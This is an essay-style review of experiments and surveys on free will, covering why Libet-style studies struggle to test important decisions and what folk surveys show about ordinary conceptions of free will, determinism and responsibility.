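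The main obstacle to testing reasoned choices is that each person has to make many of them. Maoz and colleagues gave each person 90 trials of each kind and required at least 30 usable ones. If 18 people each made 90 decisions that each donated a real $1,000, the donations would total $1.62 million. People might also stop deliberating after the first few dozen decisions and follow a rule instead, such as always favouring children's charities.

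The biggest decisions can't be repeated. Ullmann-Margalit calls a decision "opting" when it changes what a person believes and values and can't be undone, such as leaving one's country for good. Someone who has opted is no longer quite the person who faced the decision, so a second trial would not test the same thing. Big decisions are also not always the most carefully reasoned. Ullmann-Margalit mentions hearing of evidence that people handle them more carelessly than ordinary ones, though she did not know whether it was true.

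Important decisions are also hard to time. A woman who thinks about a job offer for a week may make up her mind on Wednesday, without noticing exactly when, and sign the contract on Friday. Averaging brain recordings backwards from the signature would miss the decision, and asking her every hour whether she had decided might hurry her into it.

Researchers could instead record important decisions that people have to make anyway. Some epilepsy patients have to decide whether to let surgeons remove the part of the brain where their seizures begin. If a patient made that decision while the electrodes used to locate the seizures were still in place, researchers could record a real decision with serious consequences. But each patient would provide only one trial, and surgeons put the electrodes in different places in different people.

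## Whether ordinary usage can supply the definition

Even an experiment on important decisions would need a bridge premise. Sceptics who rely on Libet's timings say they take theirs from what ordinary people believe, but they describe that belief differently. For Misirlisoy and Haggard, it is that conscious decisions start actions. For Haynes, it is that brain activity doesn't fully determine what people decide. In Why Evolution Is True's *Eddy Nahmias* (2012), the biologist Jerry Coyne says he thinks most people hold a dualist definition, which treats the will as separate from the brain. Philosophers and psychologists have been testing claims like these with surveys for about twenty years.

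### What people say free will is

In *From Uncaused Will to Conscious Choice*, Monroe and Malle (2009) asked 180 students at the University of Oregon to explain in a few lines what it means to have free will. The students mentioned making a choice or decision in 65 per cent of the answers, doing what one wants in 33 per cent, and acting without internal or external constraints in 29 per cent. Only one student wrote anything like "an uncaused cause".

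Next, 175 students read that, according to neuroscientists, free will is a false impression, neural impulses cause all our behaviour, and any feeling of control is an illusion. About half (49 per cent) rejected this, 26 per cent accepted it and the rest wavered. Of the 94 who argued against it, 55 per cent said that people still choose. Another 14 per cent said that something else causes the impulses, for example, "Neural impulses are caused due to our free will".

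Monroe and Malle found no evidence that people assume souls or indeterminism, but participants typed only a few lines, and short answers can leave assumptions unstated. Someone asked to define marriage, for example, might not mention that both people have to be alive. Monroe and Malle also count the students who accepted the neuroscientists' claim as likely compatibilists, which seems backwards, since those students had agreed that free will is an illusion.

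People's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Monroe and Malle later asked 39 people what free will requires, 28 per cent mentioned a soul. But when Wisniewski, Deutschländer and Haynes surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and Singapore for *Free will beliefs are better predicted by dualism than determinism beliefs* (2019), 77 per cent of Americans and 83 per cent of Singaporeans agreed that free will needs an immaterial soul. Coyne may therefore be right about what people will agree to, even if few would mention a soul unprompted.

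Both sets of figures appear in the most recent review of this research, Lam and Yeung's *Folk Conceptions of Free Will* (2025). The review covers 36 psychological studies published no later than 2020, with 10,176 participants in total. Lam and Yeung conclude that ordinary people think of free will mainly as the ability to choose in line with one's goals and desires, without coercion and reasonably free of constraints. They found the results on consciousness, souls and determinism inconclusive. Most of the participants were educated Americans, and only seven of the studies were preregistered.

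### Whether a free act has to start consciously

The surveys closest to Libet's experiment come from Berlin, where Haynes helped run them. In *Probing folk-psychology*, Deutschländer, Pauen and Haynes (2017) asked whether the acts in Libet-style experiments match ordinary intuitions about free action. Deutschländer's doctoral dissertation, *Alltagsintuitionen zur Willensfreiheit* (2018), describes the surveys in detail.

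In one study, 471 people, nearly all with a university-entrance qualification or a degree, rated short stories on a five-point scale of freedom. In one story, Matthias sits in front of a glass of water. In one version he becomes aware that he wants to drink it, and drinks. In another he drinks without thinking of anything, and only afterwards realises that he had wanted to all along. The table gives the average ratings for this story and a similar one about reading a book.

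| The person's attitude to the act | Aware of it before acting | Aware of it only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to do it | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Doesn't care either way | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Wants not to do it | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Deutschländer concludes that people ordinarily see a conscious wish before the act as an important condition for freedom, and that Libet was therefore studying the right kind of act. That is a fair reading of the top row. But the sceptic's premise is that an act is free *only* if a conscious intention starts it, and acts that people did without any conscious wish still scored above the midpoint of 3. Only acts that people did against their own wishes scored below it.

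None of the stories mentions brain activity that begins before the conscious wish, so nobody in this survey judged a case like Libet's.

Another of Deutschländer's surveys bears on the complaint that Libet studied the wrong acts. In it, 346 people used a seven-point scale to rate how freely Matthias takes one of two pens or signs one of two job contracts. They rated his spontaneous acts slightly freer than those he had thought over (5.5 against 5.1). The highest rating, 5.9, went to spontaneously taking one of two identical pens to write down something unimportant. Few everyday acts are closer to the wrist flexing Libet studied, so these people don't seem to share the view of philosophers who call such acts degenerate cases of freedom.

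Ordinary people may associate responsibility, but not freedom, with deliberation. In *Responsibility Without Freedom*, Vierkant, Deutschländer and colleagues (2019) gave the same stories to 133 people and had one group rate freedom and another rate responsibility, both out of 100. When the action was spontaneous instead of deliberate, the average freedom rating rose from 64 to 72, but the average responsibility rating fell from 88 to 72. Vierkant and colleagues infer that Libet-style experiments don't bear on responsibility as ordinary people understand it. If so, anyone who defines free will as the control a person needs in order to be responsible is already departing somewhat from ordinary usage.

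I would not put much weight on the word "free" in these ratings, one might say, and there is something in that.

Someone who says a spontaneous weekend feels freer than a planned one is not taking a position on free will. Participants in the Berlin surveys judged how free an act was, not whether the person had free will.

Consciousness may also matter to people for a reason unrelated to timing. In the collection that Feltz and colleagues edited, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall ask when people would credit a robot with free will. They suggest that a free agent has to care about its choices, and that caring requires feelings. Their results gave this some support. Lam and Yeung report that perceived consciousness in that study no longer had a significant direct effect on judgements of free will once the capacity for emotion was taken into account. A person could have feelings and care about their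 choices even if all their movements began unconsciously.

### A bank robbery and a house fire

Haynes's version of the ordinary belief concerns determinism, and the surveys on that question grew out of a dispute among philosophers. Nahmias explains in *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility* that incompatibilists often said ordinary people agreed with them, which put the burden of proof on compatibilists. The evidence was mostly the philosophers' own intuitions. So Nahmias, Stephen Morris, Thomas Nadelhoffer and Jason Turner asked people to imagine a future supercomputer that infallibly predicts every action, including a bank robbery. A strong majority said that the robber acted of his own free will and was to blame, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

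Infallible prediction differs from determinism, though, and Monroe and Malle suspect that people could accept the prediction without thinking about what caused the robbery. Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described a deterministic universe directly, calling it "Universe A", and got opposite answers depending on the question. When they asked whether a person in that universe could be morally responsible, 86 per cent of participants said no. Others read about a man there who burns down his house to kill his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary, and 72 per cent of them said he was responsible.

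Nichols and Knobe proposed that emotion explains the difference between abstract and concrete cases. They argued that the murders make people want to punish, and that this desire distorts their judgement. The difference has held up, including across cultures, but later studies suggest that emotion doesn't explain it.

*For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility* (Hannikainen et al., 2019) reports the largest survey, which produced the even split that Knobe discusses. The researchers recruited 5,268 people in twenty countries, and 2,381 of them read about a similar murder in a deterministic universe. Among those who passed a comprehension check, 47 per cent said the killer acted freely. Yet the average ratings for blame and deserved punishment were 4.7 and 5.0 out of 7, so some people must have blamed a man they did not consider free.

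Everyone else read about Martin, who has a chip in his brain. Scientists will use it to make him kill his friend if he decides not to, but he decides to kill him and they never interfere. This is the same kind of case as Donald and Ms White. 82 per cent said Martin acted freely, so most people don't think freedom requires the ability to do otherwise, at least in this kind of case. In the Americas, Europe and the Middle East, people generally judged Martin freer and more blameworthy than the killer in the deterministic universe, but in most of the Asian samples they judged the two men much alike.

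### Two ways to misunderstand determinism

Each side has an explanation of why the people who disagree with it are confused.

Nahmias thinks that people who deny free will under determinism often take determinism to mean that a person's thoughts have no effect. Philosophers call this mistake bypassing. Even if determinism is true, Ruth's honesty is part of what makes her hand in the wallet, but someone who makes this mistake imagines that she would have handed it in whatever she thought or wanted. Nahmias and his colleagues found support for this explanation by varying what caused people's decisions. A strong majority of participants called people free and responsible when earlier events caused their mental states, which then caused their decisions, but fewer than 20 per cent did when neural events completely caused the decisions. On this explanation, the man who burns down his house seems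 responsible because the story mentions his motive.

David Rose and Nichols reply that Nahmias may have the order wrong, and that people may first conclude that nobody in such a universe is free, then agree that thoughts make no difference there. Their statistical model fitted the data better in that order. But people gave their answers in one sitting, so the better fit is not strong evidence about which thought came first.

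The rival explanation is that people who affirm free will did not absorb the premise that the story's world is deterministic. Most people believe that the real world is not deterministic, and they may assume the same of the story. Nadelhoffer and colleagues found that only 47 per cent of participants given a concrete case, and 32 per cent given an abstract one, agreed that the people in it could not have acted otherwise. Hannikainen and colleagues excluded 31 per cent of those who read the deterministic story because these participants denied that earlier events had caused the murder.

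However, some of Nadelhoffer's participants may have meant only that the people in the story would have acted otherwise if they had wanted to. *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* reports that when researchers drew attention to the difference between this sense and the incompatibilist one, people's answers largely favoured incompatibilism.

Both mistakes are evidently common, but nobody has shown that either one explains all the answers on one side. Hannikainen and colleagues excluded participants who openly rejected determinism, and nearly half of the rest still called the killer free. They didn't test for bypassing, so some of those who denied his freedom may have made that mistake. More reflective participants were less likely to call him free, which incompatibilists might find encouraging, but the correlation was only −0.16, so reflectiveness accounts for less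 than 3 per cent of the variation in the answers.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from studies of ordinary intuitions about free will. *Surveying Freedom* reports compatibilist majorities in two studies, while Caruso, in *The folk psychology of free will*, argues from the work of Nichols, Knobe and others that ordinary intuitions are essentially libertarian. A survey by Wisniewski and colleagues suggests why both conclusions can find support. In it, 86 per cent of respondents in the United States and 92 per cent in Singapore accepted both a compatibilist and an incompatibilist definition of free will.

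### The brain-scanning cap

If predictability alone is enough to worry people, neuroscientists can worry them without establishing determinism. In *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, Nahmias and Thompson describe a future scanner, worn as a lightweight cap, that would show neuroscientists what someone will decide before the person is aware of deciding. Its predictions would be far more accurate than those of Haynes and his colleagues, which were 60 per cent accurate.

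*It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter, 2014) found that most people don't see even perfect prediction from brain activity as a threat to free will, unless it also suggests that someone might manipulate them. Its three experiments involved 588 students, about four-fifths of whom thought such technology could exist. Lam and Yeung report that in a smaller study of 44 students by Shepard and Reuter, 86 per cent said that a person had free will when neuroscientists merely predicted the person's choice, compared with 23 per cent when the neuroscientists manipulated it.

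This is hard to reconcile with the finding that fewer than 20 per cent attribute freedom when neural events completely cause a decision. Perhaps people who hear about prediction still picture someone deciding while a scanner monitors the brain, whereas people who hear only about neural causes picture nobody deciding. That would fit the bypassing explanation. But some people may assume that the scanner detects the work of a separate mind. The students who told Monroe and Malle that free will causes neural impulses could accept perfect prediction, but they would still be wrong about the brain.

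The result poses a difficulty for Haynes's argument. If ordinary people would still believe in free will when shown perfect prediction, showing them much weaker prediction doesn't refute that belief.

### Whether a test has to answer to usage

Monroe and Malle think ordinary usage does supply the definition. They argue that chemists can describe gold without asking what people believe about it, but that free will is partly defined by the people who observe it. If a scientist announced that free will is the firing of some newly discovered brain structure, we would need to know whether that structure matched what people mean by the term.

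Clark and colleagues (2019), in *Forget the Folk*, compare free will to soul mates. In a 2011 poll, 73 per cent of Americans under 45 said they believed in soul mates. Philosophers could argue about whether soul mates require immaterial souls, and surveys could measure what most people think, but neither would show whether anyone has a soul mate. People also make predictable mistakes about physics, even after studying it, and physicists don't revise mechanics to match these errors.

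Surveys are evidence about what people mean by "free will", but not that people have it or that what they mean is worth caring about. How much this matters to a sceptic depends on what the sceptic is claiming.

Mixed usage is a serious problem for the claim that neuroscience has refuted everything people ordinarily mean by free will. Most people in Wisniewski and colleagues' survey accepted definitions that philosophers treat as rivals, and a result that contradicts one of the things people believe will usually be consistent with another.

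A scientist may instead test one particular belief. This is legitimate if the scientist says which belief it is and shows that people hold it. Timing experiments could then refute the belief that conscious decisions start our actions, if the disputes about the readiness potential and W were settled in the sceptic's favour. But people can believe that free acts usually start consciously without believing that they *have* to. Lam and Yeung report a comparison of Dennett's, that showing Cupid doesn't exist doesn't show that nobody falls in love, even if some people once thought Cupid was responsible. Deutschländer's ratings suggest that a conscious wish makes an act seem freer, but that people don't treat it as essential.

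A scientist can also ignore ordinary usage and define free will independently. This is legitimate too, and it is roughly what Vargas does when he revises the concept. But the scientist can then no longer claim to have refuted an ordinary belief, and has to explain why anyone should care about what the experiment measured. *Is Free Will an Illusion* argues that because the public hears a great deal about these findings, what scientists say about free will should match what people believe about it. A newspaper reader who is told that free will is an illusion will probably not assume that the term has a special meaning.

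A better survey could separate two beliefs that sceptics tend to treat as one: a belief about how our actions begin and a belief about what makes them free. Researchers could describe someone whose brain begins preparing a movement a third of a second before she is aware of wanting to make it, and whose wish then helps to bring the movement about. They would ask one group whether their own actions ever happen like this, and a second group whether she moved freely. A third group could read a version in which the wish has no effect. If most of the first group said no and most of the second said yes, Libet's result, as sceptics read it, would show that a common belief about how actions begin is mistaken, but it would not give people with these views a reason to stop calling their actions free.
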